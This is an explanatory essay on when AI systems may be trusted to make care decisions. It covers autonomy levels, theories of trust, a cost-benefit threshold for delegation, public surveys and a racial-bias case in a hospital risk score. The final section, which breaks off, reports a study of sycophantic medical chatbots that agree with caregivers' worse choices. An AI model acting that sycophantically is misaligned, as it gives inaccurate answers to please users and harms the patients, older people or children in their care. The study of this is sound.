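# Trust and guarantees before AI systems make healthcare, eldercare and childcare decisions

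## What is handed over when an AI system makes a care decision

The roles of AI systems in the care of patients, older people and children range from looking up facts to acting unsupervised. Delegation is at the far end of that range, where a system's decision takes effect without a person approving that case first. People routinely delegate small choices to software, such as which film to watch or which road to take home. Mistakes in care do more harm, often to someone other than the person who chose the software.

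When a sixty-year-old man's blood-pressure tablets run out, somebody has to decide whether to renew the prescription, change the dose or ask him to come in, based on his recent readings, his blood tests and whatever else he takes. Utah has tried letting software handle renewals in a pilot. A woman with dementia wants to walk to the shop, as she has done for forty years, but she got lost once last winter. Somebody has to decide whether to let her out, weighing a daily pleasure against the risk that she comes to harm. A father who tells a chatbot at three in the morning that his small daughter has a fever and won't drink needs to know whether to wait until morning or drive to the hospital.

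### From information to delegation

In each of these cases software could do anything from supplying a fact to settling the matter, so it means little to hear that a clinic or a family "uses AI". Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, a paper in the Journal of Medical Internet Research, sort clinical systems into five levels, A0 to A4. Two things fix the level: who has the authority to carry out the action, and whether a human authorises the particular case. Applied to the three decisions, the levels come out roughly like this:

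| Level | Prescription renewal | Walk to the shop | Child's fever |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0, informational support | Lists readings and blood tests | Shows a carer where the woman is | Gives general guidance on fever |
| A1, advisory decision support | Recommends renewing at the same dose | Advises the carer against a walk today | Advises the father to go to hospital now |
| A2, human-confirmed execution | Fills in the prescription; a clinician signs | Proposes locking the door; a carer confirms | Fills in a booking with the night doctor; a nurse confirms |
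| A3, bounded delegated action | Renews listed drugs for stable patients | Locks the door within hours the family set | Books the visit, or closes the request |
| A4, adaptive autonomous management | Adjusts doses and check-ups over months | Learns her habits and changes the hours | Follows the illness and changes the plan |

Liu and Liu call the line between A1 and A2 the action-enablement boundary. Below it, the system produces words, and a person who agrees with them still has to act. At A2, the system has prepared an action, and a human must release it with an explicit, informed authorisation for that case. The delegation boundary lies between A2 and A3, where case-by-case authorisation is no longer required. A daughter who sets a rule that the door locks after dark has authorised the locking in advance rather than each evening, so the lock is at A3 however carefully she thought about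 the rule.

The rating applies to a task and an action within a particular workflow, so one product can have several ratings. The chatbot that advises the father is rated A1. If a clinic lets the same conversation determine which families a nurse rings back, the chatbot is rated A3 for that task, and the father may never find out.

His case also shows how the level alone can mislead. He formally makes the decision, but a frightened parent with no medical training and nobody to ask will probably follow the advice on the screen. Liu and Liu call this effect decision influence and treat it as a separate descriptor that doesn't change the level. That keeps the scale simple, but it means a system rated A1 can determine an outcome almost as firmly as one rated A3.

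*A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* also marks Level 3 as the critical transition, from advice to delegated execution. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of the field, treats drafting orders for a clinician and placing them as different levels of agency, and would limit the system according to how reversible and consequential the action is. Reversibility matters most when software controls physical objects. In a companion paper, *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*, Liu and Liu (2026) propose that a system's authority over physical action should depend on whether people can detect a failure, interrupt it, and reverse or compensate for it, and on whether its consequences stay bounded. For example, a carer in the house can easily unlock a door that was locked by mistake, but the mistake is very hard to reverse if there is a fire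 and the carer is out.

The A0 to A4 scale is a proposal from November 2026. The proposal calls for independent tests of whether different raters would assign the same level. It treats greater autonomy as optional because a hospital may have good reasons to stay at A1 or A2 permanently.

### Reliance, trust and what would justify them

Anyone who moves a decision to A3 relies on the system. Reliance means acting on a system's output as if it were right. Trust is the willingness to rely on the system while exposed to harm if it fails. One can easily exist without the other. *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), by the philosopher Annette Baier, describes shoppers who learn that somebody has poisoned food at the local shop. They may have nowhere else to buy food, so they keep relying on the shop after they stop trusting it. The father may similarly rely on his chatbot without trusting it.

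For Baier, trust depends on another's good will, while reliance may rest only on their habits. Kant's neighbours, for example, relied on his regular habits to tell the time. If he had slept in one day, they would have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. Baier called trust "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", and described it as a three-part relation in which A trusts B with some valued thing C and leaves B discretion in looking after it.

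Even small errands involve discretion. A reader objected to Baier that a child sent to post a letter has none. She answered that the child might find the mailbox sealed, as people in Washington did on Inauguration Day, and that one trusts him to bring the letter home rather than leave it on the ledge. A prescription renewal system will also meet situations its rules don't cover, such as a new kidney problem in a patient's chart. Passing such a case to a human, which is called escalation, is like bringing the letter home. Discretion also lets the trusted party do harm and hide it, so anyone who trusts is exposed to harm that nobody has noticed yet.

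*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) gives the definition of trust that later researchers have used most: a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something important to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control that party. The paper distinguishes trust from trustworthiness, the properties that would justify trust, and identifies three that recur in earlier work: ability, benevolence and integrity. Predictability is not enough, because a manager who punishes everyone who brings bad news is predictable, but his staff will not risk bringing him any. In care, high scores on a medical test are evidence of a system's ability, but they don't show whether a prescription-renewal system serves the patient or the company that sells the tablets.

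*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) extended the idea to machines. It defined trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine, will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour, and it depends on workload and lack of time as well as trust. Lee and See wanted calibration, a match between people's trust and the machine's real capabilities. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted a faulty navigation system and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit. On this account, a campaign to raise trust in care software would do harm wherever the software deserves less trust than it already gets.

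Trust in an AI system may be better understood as trust in the developer, the hospital and the regulator behind it. Some would object to talk of trusting the software itself, because it bears no one good or ill will and so can fail but cannot betray. Baier's account points that way, and Mayer and colleagues confine their definition to parties whom the truster perceives as acting with volition. But Baier explicitly counted firms and nations among the "artificial" persons one can trust, and there is some evidence that clinicians also place trust in institutions. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands and found that they largely left trust and accountability to institutions. It is worrying that the clinicians also reported little legal or organisational support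 for dealing with errors, though sixteen people in one country can't establish a general pattern.

The objection seems right about blame but less persuasive about evidence. When a renewal goes wrong, a company or a clinic owes the patient an answer. However, a well-meaning hospital can still install a system that behaves badly in cases nobody foresaw, and the hospital's good intentions do not protect the patient from that. Trustworthiness here therefore covers both how the system behaves and who is responsible for it, and both need to be checked.

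Assurance is the material for that check. *Trust & Safety* (Devitt, Horne and colleagues, 2021), a chapter of an Australian robotics roadmap, uses the term for giving people "justified confidence" that an increasingly autonomous system will work dependably, hold up under difficult conditions and operate safely. In care, assurance includes commitments as well as evidence, but it is not proof. A guarantee is narrower. It makes a stated claim under stated conditions, and someone is accountable for it, so "our system is safe" does not qualify. A guarantee for the renewal might be that, for adults on these twelve drugs with stable readings in the past six months, the system will renew wrongly in fewer than one case in ten thousand, and that the company will compensate any patient the system harms. The figures are made up, but an outsider could test or enforce each part of this guarantee.

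### Value alignment

The rough technical counterpart of benevolence is value alignment, the match between what a system pursues and what the relevant people value. The best-known demand for it is in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), 23 principles that AI researchers and others drew up at a conference in California. The institute, the non-profit that organised the conference, reports that at least 90% of participants supported each principle. Under the tenth, designers should build highly autonomous systems so that their goals and behaviour "can be assured to align with human values throughout their operation".

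*How Do We Align Artificial Intelligence with Human Values?* (Conn, 2017) reports that several signatories wanted to change the principle's wording. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of machine learning, thought "assured" might be too strong, since perfect alignment may be impossible, and preferred something like a promise to do one's best. Toby Walsh would have removed "highly", because a system with little autonomy should share human values too. Francesca Rossi wanted the principle to cover systems that work closely with a human who makes the final decision. The father's chatbot supports Walsh's and Rossi's points, since it has no authority to act but its priorities still matter a great deal to his daughter. Bengio's doubt is more fundamental, because a promise of best efforts covers only the developer's conduct, and a family would still want to know how the system will behave.

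The requirement "throughout their operation" is also hard to meet. Developers update software after its release, so a test from the spring may not describe the system in use by autumn.

Care also challenges the usual idea of what alignment requires. One technique, inverse reinforcement learning, has the machine observe what a person does, infer the goal behind it and adopt that goal. Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, sees something of a caregiving relationship in this, since the stronger party takes on the aims of the weaker. But he argues that this is not enough, because a child or a frail old person may be unable to demonstrate what they want, much good care is help nobody asked for, and carers, especially those looking after children, often have to refuse a request or physically stop someone. Most people would not call it looking after the woman if a machine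 inferred her goal from her coat and her walk to the door and let her out every time, or if it ignored her goal and never let her out. She and her daughter may also disagree about what looking after her would involve.

### The position of the person cared for

Someone who dislikes a film recommendation can see that it was bad, complain, and cancel the subscription, which gives the company a reason to improve even without a regulator. When an AI system makes a care decision, each of these checks fails.

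The man with the tablets is the best placed of the three because he can agree to the service, complain and go elsewhere, but even he cannot feel whether his blood pressure is under control. The woman with dementia may not have understood what her daughter installed, and if she protests at the locked door, the people around her may attribute the protest to her illness. The feverish child chose nothing, cannot describe her symptoms well, and does not know a chatbot is involved. For both the woman and the child, a surrogate, meaning a person who decides for someone who cannot, delegates to the AI system. The surrogate may also benefit, as when the daughter sleeps through the night because the door is locked. She may love her mother and judge well, but her satisfaction with the product is weak evidence of how it affects her mother.

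Moral philosophy has often modelled cooperation on contracts between rough equals, which Baier thought had hidden what trust is like for people who depend on others. An infant cannot make a contract and is maximally vulnerable whether or not it trusts. Baier later clarified in *Response to Olli Lagerspetz* (1997) that trust need not begin with a voluntary act of acceptance. In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik makes a similar point about carers. Care is often profoundly asymmetric, and carers widen their own interests to include those of the person they care for instead of trading interests with them. A company that sells care software does so by contract, usually with a hospital or a relative. The person cared for depends on the contract's terms without being a party to it. This is a large part of why user satisfaction works well enough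 for films but is a poor substitute for assurance in care.

### Why delegate anyway

The main argument is that there are too few carers. Christian describes a shortfall that political leaders think human labour cannot fill. In 2018, Japan's government predicted that the country would lack 370,000 caregivers by 2025, and it had already spent more than $300 million on research into care robots. The forecast explains why governments looked to these machines, but it isn't evidence that they would help.

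Where staff are available, screen work takes up their time. Zhai (2026), in *From digital servitude to AI residents*, describes how clinicians lose attention to fragmented systems and repetitive digital work. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, an interview study, a nurse thought that automatic coordination of the next steps would take over much of the organisational work, but said they would still want to know what the system had done.

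This kind of relief does not always require delegation. Zhai proposes a system that prepares low-risk work for a clinician to review, which is close to A2. As an invented example, suppose a nurse needs three minutes to handle a renewal from scratch and one minute to check a prepared one. A thousand renewals then take 50 hours by hand and about 17 hours at A2. At A3, if the system escalates a fifth of the cases and the nurse handles those from scratch, they take 10 hours. In this example, most of the time is saved at A2, where the nurse still approves every renewal. Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, argue that the system should act alone on a subset of cases and support the clinician on the others. Their case is strongest where checking the work takes nearly as long as doing it, because then A2 saves little time.

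Access to care is a stronger argument for delegation than saving time. A father who needs a decision about his child at three in the morning may have no nurse to confirm it, and a system that has to wait for one can't help him for hours. His alternatives are a search engine or a guess, so the fair comparison is with those, not with an attentive paediatrician he can't reach.

PHTI's *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026) describes many health systems as uneasy about moving from some human involvement to little or none, and finds that the technology is advancing faster than the evidence and policy needed for adoption. It came out of a November 2025 workshop on autonomous blood-pressure management and mental health chatbots, held by the Peterson Health Technology Institute, a US non-profit. *Clinical AI agents* (Ardic, 2026), a review from November, likewise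 found relatively few prospective evaluations in routine practice. Staff shortages strengthen the case for delegating decisions to AI, but they also make it less likely that somebody will be on duty to take the cases an A3 system escalates.

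## How the stakes set the assurance people need

Delegation can be worthwhile even when a system makes more mistakes than a person would, as long as the mistakes do little harm and the saving is large enough. For a given saving, the more harm each mistake does, the fewer extra mistakes are acceptable.

### A threshold for delegation

Suppose that a human deciding some kind of case makes a harmful error at rate h, and the system does so at rate q. Each harmful error causes a loss L, and each delegated decision saves c, in the same units as L. A human decision then costs hL in errors on average, plus the effort c. A system decision costs qL. Delegation pays when qL < hL + c, and dividing by L gives the threshold:

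q < h + c/L

The term c/L is the margin by which the system may be worse than the human. Two invented cases show how much it varies.

| | Choosing a film | Renewing a prescription |
|---|---|---|
| Saving per decision (c) | 10 minutes | $100 |
| Loss per harmful error (L) | 2 hours | $1,000,000 |
| Margin (c/L) | About 8 percentage points | 1 in 10,000 |
| Average extra loss per decision if the system errs 5 percentage points more often than people think | 6 minutes | $50,000 |

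Someone who picks a bad film on 30% of evenings still gains from software that picks one on up to 38% of them, because she saves ten minutes of scrolling. The renewal allows a much smaller increase in errors. If clinicians make harmful errors in 20 out of 10,000 renewals, the system has to make fewer than 21. That limit assumes a renewal saves $100, and a routine one may save much less. If it saves $10, the system's rate of harmful errors can exceed the clinicians' rate by less than 1 in 100,000.

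As L grows, the margin shrinks towards zero and the condition becomes q < h, so high stakes do not by themselves call for a perfect system, or even for one much better than a clinician. But the loss from misjudging q grows with L. A viewer who overrates her film software by five percentage points loses six minutes per film, and she will probably notice within a few weeks. The same misjudgement about the renewal system would cost $50,000 per renewal. A clinic near the threshold needs to know both error rates to within about 1 in 10,000, which takes at least tens of thousands of cases, and it may never have counted its own clinicians' errors. So it is reasonable to accept a film recommender on almost no evidence but to want a great deal of evidence before software renews a prescription, even if the two systems err equally often.

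The human error rate, h, also has to be that of whoever would decide without the AI, which for the father at three in the morning is himself. If he would guess wrong one time in ten, a chatbot that is wrong one time in twenty helps him. But this comparison can also excuse bad service, because a health system that lets its waiting lists grow raises h for everyone on them, and so lowers the accuracy required of any software it offers them instead.

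### What the threshold leaves out

L can vary for the same decision, because it depends on whether anyone can undo the error. A viewer who gives up on a bad film after ten minutes loses ten minutes rather than two hours. L then equals c, the margin is 100 percentage points, and delegation is worthwhile at any error rate. If a pharmacist catches nine in ten harmful renewals before the patient takes a tablet, the average loss falls to $100,000 and the margin widens to 1 in 1,000. A good safeguard can therefore justify delegation just as a more accurate system can. The formula also assumes that human and system errors cause equal losses. If colleagues catch a clinician's errors more often than the software's, so that the average system error does twice the damage, the system needs roughly half the clinician's error rate to break even.

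The assurance people need also depends on how soon errors are noticed. The film viewer knows by the end of the evening whether the software chose well, so she can test it by using it. A wrongly renewed tablet may damage a man's kidneys for months before a blood test reveals it, while the system keeps repeating the error. At 1,000 renewals a day and one harmful error per 1,000, a clinic that spots the problem the next day has harmed one patient, and a clinic that takes six months has harmed about 180. Users who can leave can also limit the harm, at least to themselves, but the woman behind the locked door can't leave.

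The threshold gives the right answer only if L includes everyone's losses. A clinic that saves $100 per renewal and expects to pay for only a tenth of any harm would calculate a margin of 1 in 1,000, ten times looser than if it counted the patient's losses too. Some people would reject the threshold even if L included all losses. At a margin of 1 in 10,000, one extra patient suffers a million-dollar harm for every 10,000 renewals that each save $100. The total savings equal the harm, but the injured patient may have received none of them, and many people would not accept a serious injury to one person in exchange for convenience for others.

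Finally, the formula uses averages, but a single system's errors tend to occur together. Suppose that 100,000 patients renew each month and that 1 in 1,000 comes to harm on average. If many clinicians err independently, about 100 patients are harmed each month, and rarely fewer than 70 or more than 130. A single system could have the same average if it harmed no one for 99 months and then, after a faulty update, harmed 10,000 patients in the hundredth. Hospitals can cope with 100 extra patients a month far more easily than with 10,000 at once. However, a developer who finds the fault can correct it everywhere in a day, which is much faster than anyone could retrain a thousand clinicians.

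### Whether recommendations are really low-stakes

The film example is low-stakes because an adult is choosing one film, sees the result and can switch it off. Much recommendation software works differently. A social media feed picks the next post or video hundreds of times a day, often by ranking them by how likely the user is to watch or click on them. That likelihood is a proxy measure, a quantity that a system predicts or optimises in place of the thing that matters. The loss from any one bad pick is close to zero, so nearly every pick would pass a threshold applied to each one separately, but the losses add up. If 100 million people each waste one minute a day, together they lose about 190 years every day.

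For children, the possible harm is more serious than wasted time. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in 2017. The coroner at her inquest concluded in 2022 that she died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and the negative effects of online content. The coroner also found that algorithms had selected some of this material without her requesting it. Nearly everything that makes the film choice safe was missing. She was a child and already ill, and no single post would have looked like an error to the company that served it.

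One death cannot show how common such harm is, and studies of whole populations have found much weaker effects. Orben and Przybylski (2019), in *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents in Britain and the United States and found that technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. Twenge, Haidt and colleagues replied in *Underestimating digital media harm* (2020) that this measure makes real differences look trivial, and that combining social media with television and other uses hides stronger links among girls. Correlations of either size do not show whether heavy use makes teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers use their phones more. They also concern social media or screens in general, not the ranking of feeds.

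Two official American reviews from 2023 looked at much the same research but asked different questions. A committee of the National Academies asked whether researchers had proved harm, and found that the literature did not show that social media causes changes in adolescent health at the population level. The Surgeon General asked whether anyone had shown safety, and said in an advisory on youth mental health that nobody could yet conclude that social media was safe enough for children. Both can be right, and the choice between their questions ought to depend on L. A small average effect is compatible with severe harm to a few, and a feed reaches so many children that even a very rare severe harm happens repeatedly. The committee's question is good enough for an adult's film, but the Surgeon General's is more appropriate for a feed that a depressed teenager scrolls at night, which puts the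 feed closer to the renewal than to the film.

### Experiments on stakes and aversion to algorithms

It is less clear that people's own demands for assurance follow the stakes. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) summarised their experiments for marketing managers in *Let the Machine Decide*, which reported that consumers rely less on algorithms for more consequential tasks, such as diagnosing a disease. Their full paper drew on four online lab studies with over 1,400 participants and two field studies with over 56,000. It focused on whether a task seems objective, which sometimes mattered more than the stakes. In one experiment, consumers saw online ads for dating or financial advice from a human or an algorithm. For dating, 2.1% clicked on the human's ad and 0.5% on the algorithm's. For finance, the figures were 1.8% and 1.6%. Bad financial advice can easily do more harm than a bad date, so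 the stakes alone can't explain the pattern.

*The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, by Filiz, Judek and colleagues, reports a more direct test. In November 2020, 143 students at a German university played a business owner who had to assign a service to an algorithm or to human experts. The students knew that the algorithm succeeded 70% of the time and the humans 60%, and each earned €4 extra if the service succeeded. Only the task differed between students. It was either serious (reading MRI scans, assessing criminal case files or driving passengers) or trivial (matchmaking, choosing recipes or forecasting the weather). The algorithm was always the better choice, but only 50.7% of students chose it for the serious tasks, compared with 70.8% for the trivial ones.

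Filiz and colleagues call this the tragedy of algorithm aversion, because people avoid the better option when errors do the most damage. By the threshold they are right, since a ten-point advantage is worth more when L is large. But outside a laboratory, patients don't get a reliable figure of 70%. Someone who has learned to stick with an accountable human in serious matters until they see good evidence may have brought that sensible habit into an artificial game. The sample was also small, and the stories differed in more than their seriousness, as the researchers acknowledge. They also cite an earlier study by Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova that found the size of the consequences made no difference.

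*Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019), the standard reference in medicine, found across a series of experiments that people were less likely to use healthcare from an automated provider and would pay less for it. The proposed explanation is "uniqueness neglect", the worry that a machine will miss what is particular about one's own case. People who saw themselves as more unique resisted more. The resistance went away when the care was for somebody else or was described as personalised, or when the AI supported a human's decision instead of replacing it.

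Researchers disagreed about how strong the resistance was. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, re-examined three of the studies, on skin cancer screening, emergency triage and pacemaker surgery. Participants had rated their preference between two providers on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant no preference. When the machine was described as slightly better than the human, the average ratings were 4.64, 4.75 and 5.25 in its favour, and when it was described as much better, they rose to between 5.48 and 5.97. People therefore preferred the better machine, though less strongly than they preferred an equally superior human. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020), in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute*, replied that they had claimed only that people resist medical AI when all else is equal, and that people weigh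 this resistance against other considerations.

That answer fits the threshold quite well. A dislike of machines acts like an extra cost, which reduces the saving c. If a patient would pay $50 to avoid the renewal software, the margin falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, which a slightly more accurate system would make up for. Uniqueness neglect is different, because it is partly a belief about q. A man with an unusual kidney condition has good reason to doubt that an average error rate applies to him, and a lower average wouldn't resolve that doubt.

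Later work mostly supports this mixed picture. In *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, a US experiment from 2023, 52.9% of participants chose a human doctor and 47.1% chose an AI clinic. The odds of choosing the AI rose by 48% if the patient's own doctor said studies had proved it more accurate than specialists. A meta-analysis described by MIT Sloan found that people prefer AI only when it seems more capable than humans and the decision doesn't seem to need personalisation. People may not have a general aversion to algorithms. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) had people evaluate answers to economic questions and found that they did not systematically favour the human ones.

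*More AI, Less Care-Seeking*, a national survey experiment on family doctor services in China, varied how much of the care AI handled. People's intention to seek care stayed fairly stable at low levels of AI involvement but dropped sharply once AI became the main decision-maker. Credentials specific to medicine only partly reduced the drop. The sharp fall suggests that people care about who holds authority over the decision as well as how much AI is involved.

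But some reactions to AI do not depend on the stakes. *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* had 1,276 adults rate a doctor, with or without a mention that the doctor used AI. The average trustworthiness rating was 3.88 with no mention of AI, 3.66 if the doctor used it for administration, and 3.61 if the doctor used it for treatment. Ratings did not differ significantly between the three uses tested (administration, diagnosis and treatment), even though administration has much lower stakes than treatment.

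### What people asked for in 2025 and 2026

The link to risk is clearer in surveys that ask about several uses. For *Attitudes to technology and AI in health care* (2026), the Health Foundation, a charity that researches health policy, surveyed 8,000 members of the UK public between July and October 2025. Two thirds (66%) supported AI for administration, such as sending letters or planning rotas, and 54% supported it for patient care. The charity told half the sample that staff would check the AI's decisions and the other half that they would not. With a check, 50% were happy for the NHS to use AI to choose their medicine or treatment and 35% were not. Support was much lower across the uses without a check, and the drop was largest for diagnosis and treatment.

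When the Health Foundation made people choose between two priorities, 72% put having plenty of evidence that tools work ahead of getting them quickly, and 70% put a human check ahead of the fastest possible test results. People were more evenly split on advice, with 55% saying it was more important always to hear from a person and 45% saying it was more important to get advice as quickly as possible. A well-run service might provide both things people were made to choose between.

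Support for clinical AI looks lower in King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026), which surveyed 2,093 adults in March 2026. In that survey, 37% supported using AI to help NHS staff with clinical decisions and 38% opposed it. Much of the difference may come from the question format, since 23% chose a middle option. If an NHS-approved AI disagreed with a doctor's diagnosis, only 7% would follow the AI on the grounds that it might be more accurate, while 55% wanted a second doctor to review the case. The share who trusted a doctor more than AI to predict who is at risk of a stroke fell from 58% to 45% when the question described a doctor at the end of a long shift, so people do seem to take a doctor's fatigue into account when something draws their attention to it.

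The link to stakes is weaker outside medicine. *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (Horton, 2025) reports on a poll of more than 2,000 UK adults for Nesta, an innovation charity. In the poll, 40% trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly, and comfort with AI was almost the same for the NHS (38%), transport (37%) and education (36%). However, resistance can be strong when AI is used in the care of people who depend on others. A regional survey by NHS North East and North Cumbria found wide opposition to AI in paediatrics, end-of-life care and mental health, but support for AI that assists staff.

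The largest inquiry into these views was by the UK's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which recommended, among other things, granting permission in stages. According to *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), the government's announcement of 10 September, the Commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people over a year. It found broad support for AI in healthcare, provided there are strong safety standards, meaningful human oversight and openness about when AI is in use. The total combines representative polling with a call for evidence and meetings with industry, so its size is weak evidence that the views are representative.

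We can learn more about people's reasons from the workshops that fed into it. In March and April 2026, 78 members of the public took part in workshops in York, Milton Keynes and Cardiff, where they had time to discuss how AI in healthcare should be regulated. Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities* reports that they made accuracy their highest priority and generally expected an AI tool to be at least as good as the relevant clinician. This expectation is almost exactly what the threshold becomes when the stakes are high and the margin disappears. Participants wanted stricter requirements for tools that help diagnose patients and accepted lighter ones for administration. They ranked speed below both accuracy and oversight.

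The 78 workshop participants also wanted robust oversight for every use, including low-risk ones, which the formula alone would not justify. *The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care* (Thornton, Gardner and colleagues, 2026), the full report on the workshops and polling, likewise treats accuracy and human oversight as essential conditions of public support. One plausible reason is that oversight substitutes for knowing q, since people who cannot check an error rate can still ask for a qualified person to keep watch. The participants' views cannot show what percentage of the country agrees, but because they were formed through discussion, they are arguably a better guide to what would satisfy the public than quick answers to a pollster.

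### What people do with health chatbots

In the King's College London survey, 76% of the public wanted official approval for AI tools in patient care even if that slowed adoption. But 15% of adults had used a chatbot for health advice instead of contacting a GP or another NHS service, and 10% had used one for mental health support instead of seeing a trained professional. Among those who had used AI for health advice, 21% had at some point decided against seeking professional care because of a chatbot's response, while 76% said a chatbot's response had at some point encouraged them to seek it.

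This isn't necessarily hypocrisy, because the 15% and the 76% may be partly different people, and the two questions concern different situations. A person at home can ignore a chatbot's advice, whereas a patient may have no say over what a hospital's software does. People at home also have worse alternatives to AI. A quarter of those who used AI for health said they were waiting too long for NHS services, and 39% weren't sure their concern was serious enough for a GP. For them c is large and h may be high, so even a fairly unreliable chatbot could meet the threshold for being worth consulting. But they have to estimate q themselves, and users who were unsure whether their problem was serious are badly placed to judge whether the chatbot's answer was right.

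Stated attitudes can also rest on a mistaken picture of current practice. The public's typical guess was that 39% of GPs use AI in clinical decisions, but a 2025 survey of GPs found that 8% did. Experience may also change attitudes. Of the 171 people who said that a clinician had used a chatbot in their consultation, 54% had felt comfortable with it, while only 24% of everyone else thought they would. The 171 may have been unusually relaxed about technology to begin with, so the gap doesn't prove that familiarity reassures people, but it is a reason not to treat hypothetical answers as forecasts.

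Heavy use of the chatbots is not evidence that they deserve it either. Digital Health Insights reports that in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, by Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, participants rated AI advice with clear factual mistakes as valid and trustworthy, and said they would follow it about as often as a doctor's advice or more often. PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* cautions that the comparison might come out differently against doctors who were clearly giving their best answers. That would narrow the gap between the AI and the doctors, but would not explain why people failed to notice the mistakes.

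The problem is that trust responds to what users can see, such as fluent and confident prose. Castelo and colleagues asked people to rely on an algorithm to predict a stock index. People relied on it less when share prices were described as a matter of feeling, but this effect disappeared among those who had read that algorithms can make art and music and understand emotions, even though the forecasts were no better.

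Good outcomes can mislead in the same way. In the King's survey, 59% of those who used AI for health advice thought it had been good for their physical health, but most minor illnesses get better whatever anyone advises. Suppose that of 100 feverish children, 98 would recover at home and two need a hospital. A chatbot that tells every parent to wait until morning will seem right to 98 families, who will trust it more the next time, even though its advice was wrong for both children who needed a hospital.

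## Whose values a care system should follow

The claim that a care system acts on human values means little until someone specifies whose values it should follow, and on which question. Without those details, the maker of a chatbot that reassures every parent could make the same claim.

A woman with dementia values her walk to the shop. Her daughter wants her to be safe, and also wants to get some sleep herself. Her doctor has a professional duty to protect her health and worries that she will break a hip. The insurer or council that pays for her care would rather not pay for a nursing home. The public, through the law, restricts how far anyone may lock an adult in. An AI-controlled door lock could be designed to prioritize the values of any of these five, and the company selling it could call it aligned in every case.

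No single party has the best claim on every question. An adult who understands his situation has the strongest claim over his own body, so a man on blood pressure tablets may accept higher pressure to avoid a side effect he hates. His clinician knows better which doses are dangerous, but that is mostly a question of fact rather than values. Whoever pays has some claim over what to fund, because money spent on one patient is not available for another. The public has a claim where patients compete for something scarce, such as a donor kidney. A surrogate makes the decision, but should make it by the patient's values or for the patient's good, not by her own preferences.

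### Predicted cost in place of medical need

Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients who need them most. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the scores that one widely used product gave to 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital. By industry estimates, health systems apply such tools to about 200 million people a year.

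The developers had no direct measure of patients' needs, so they trained the software to predict a proxy, each patient's total medical costs in the following year. Sicker people have higher costs on average, but costs also depend on whether people get treatment. Black patients' costs were $1,801 a year lower than those of White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Likely reasons include trouble getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. The software therefore scored Black patients as healthier than equally sick White patients, even though its developers had left race out of the data.

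The hospital automatically selected patients whose scores were above the 97th percentile. At that percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the next patient on each side was equally ill. This raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

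Checking the predictions for accuracy would not have revealed the problem. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 and White patients $34,059, so the software predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Better data would not have helped, because even a perfect forecast of costs understates the needs of people who get less care.

Predicting cost was reasonable from the payer's point of view, since the programmes partly aimed to save money. The mistake was to treat the payer's concern as a measure of the patient's need. *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*, by Morse, reports that the company behind the product called the study's conclusions "misleading" because health systems use many data elements other than cost to select patients. The hospital's doctors had other information and could enrol patients whom the software had not picked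 automatically. But 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black, against 18.3% in a simulation that chose at random among patients with similar scores, a difference that could easily be chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the Black share to 26.9%. Human review corrected very little of the error, perhaps because the score had already influenced which patients the doctors considered.

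Changing the proxy worked much better. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients, where Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. An index that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The index is still a proxy, though, because a count of diagnosed conditions will miss illness in people who rarely see a doctor.

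### When a caregiver asks for worse care

Unlike a system that ranks patients by cost, a chatbot at home takes its instructions from whoever is typing. Developers train many of these chatbots to be helpful to that person, which can lead to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users even when that makes the answers less accurate. When the user is a caregiver, those inaccurate answers can harm the patient.

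In *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (October 2026), Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues tested this on 450 cases, split equally between older people, children and animals. A language model wrote the cases from clinical guidelines and professional reference works. Each case had a course of action that the source supported and a worse alternative. The model under test played a doctor or vet, while another model played the caregiver for up to five turns.

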